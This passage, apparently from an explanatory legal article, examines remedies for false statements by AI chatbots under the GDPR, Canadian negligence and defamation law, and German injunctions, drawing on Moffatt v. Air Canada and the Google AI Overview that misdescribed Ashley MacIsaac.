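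Article 19 of the GDPR could also help with people who have already read the claim. It requires a company that corrects or erases personal data to tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Lawmakers were probably thinking of businesses that pass records to each other, but a chatbot that tells ten logged-in patients that Velling is a fraud has arguably disclosed personal data to ten recipients, and writing to them wouldn't take disproportionate effort. If regulators accepted that reading, developers would be legally required to send the correction message that a careful developer might otherwise send voluntarily.

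### An airline's chatbot and a cancelled concert

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It stated that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which didn't allow applications after the trip. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, then applied for the reduction but didn't get it. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and the airline offered a $200 coupon.

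Moffatt refused the coupon and took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because the argument treated the chatbot as a separate legal person. He found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it owed Moffatt a duty of care, the information was misleading, the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money.

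The link to the correct policy didn't excuse Air Canada. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a website is right and another wrong. The Munich court later reasoned similarly about Google's links.

The award was about $650 in damages, or $812 with interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot may not have been a language model, since the conversation took place weeks before ChatGPT was released. But the reasoning doesn't depend on the technology. A company that offers customers information through a chatbot is responsible for taking care that the information is accurate, even if another firm built the software, so Moffatt didn't have to identify the developer.

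This kind of claim protects the reader of a false statement, not the person it describes, so Velling would have to use defamation law. A patient who relied on a chatbot's accusation and paid for an unnecessary trip to another dentist might have a claim against whoever offered the chatbot. Courts are more willing to find a duty of care when the two sides have a commercial relationship, so the patient would have an easier case against their own insurer than against the operator of a free search engine.

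Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler from Nova Scotia, has a legal claim against Google. In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation cancelled one of his concerts after a Google AI Overview falsely described him as a sex offender. The system had apparently combined information about him and another man with the same surname. The First Nation apologised to him. Google said its overviews change often and that it uses such mistakes to improve its systems.

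Canadian law favours MacIsaac more than American law would. He has to show that the words would damage his reputation, that they referred to him, and that at least one other person read them. The court then presumes that the words are false and caused harm, and Google has to prove a defence. He doesn't have to show that Google was negligent or knew of the error, even though he is well known.

Unlike the plaintiffs in several American cases, he can also point to a reader who believed the claim and acted on it. Google could still argue that it didn't publish the words in the legal sense, or that it was only passing on other people's content. The Munich judgment would not bind a Canadian court on these arguments, though the court might find it persuasive. No court seems to have decided yet whether Google is liable to him.

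### What each remedy gives the injured person

| | Injunction | Rectification | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Munich publishers, Campact | noyb's complaints | Moffatt |
| Who can use it | People and organisations | People only | Anyone with a recognised loss |
| Fault | Not needed for the order, but needed for a fine | Not needed for a correction | Depends on the claim |
| What the person gets | The statement stops, with fines if it returns | Correct or erased data | Money |
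| Speed so far | Weeks to months | Years, when the company refuses | Over a year, even for a small claim |
| Readers who saw the error | Nothing automatic | Possibly a message, under Article 19 | Nothing automatic |

If Velling practised in Germany, she should probably start by seeking an injunction, because each further answer could drive away another patient. She would have to apply quickly, since German courts may refuse an interim order to someone who waits more than a few weeks after learning of the statement. She could send the GDPR request on the same day, because it is free and starts the one-month period for a response.

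An injunction doesn't compensate her for the patients she has lost. The Munich publishers asked for no compensation in those proceedings, and would need a separate claim to get any. Damages would cover her loss, but the developer can treat a small award like Moffatt's as a business expense and leave the chatbot unchanged. Rectification comes closest to giving her what she wants, a product that gives correct information about her, but it is the remedy that has worked least well in practice.

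None of the three claims normally requires the company to explain what caused the error. The Munich order bars Google from making certain statements, and Google could comply without finding out why its system confused two firms. xAI lost in Hamburg without responding. According to the tribunal, Air Canada gave no information about the nature of its chatbot, which only made it easier to find that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care.

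The GDPR offers a partial exception. Article 15 lets people ask what data a company holds about them, who has received it, and any available information about where it came from. If the accusation against Velling came from a web page that the chatbot retrieved, the developer might have to name the page, and she would know where to complain next. But the developer can answer that no source is available, which may be true if the accusation was a guess, and Article 15 doesn't require it to run experiments to find out where the accusation came from. noyb's 2024 complaint alleged that OpenAI hadn't properly answered basic questions about data, sources and recipients.

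A data protection authority has stronger powers, because it can order a company to hand over information and can inspect its systems. But it doesn't have to publish what it finds, and Velling can't force it to investigate the cause in any depth. American lawsuits are slower and harder to win, but they give plaintiffs broad access to the defendant's documents, which German courts generally don't. Even if he loses, Robby Starbuck may therefore learn more about why Google's AI made false claims about him than the Munich publishers will learn about the errors in their case.
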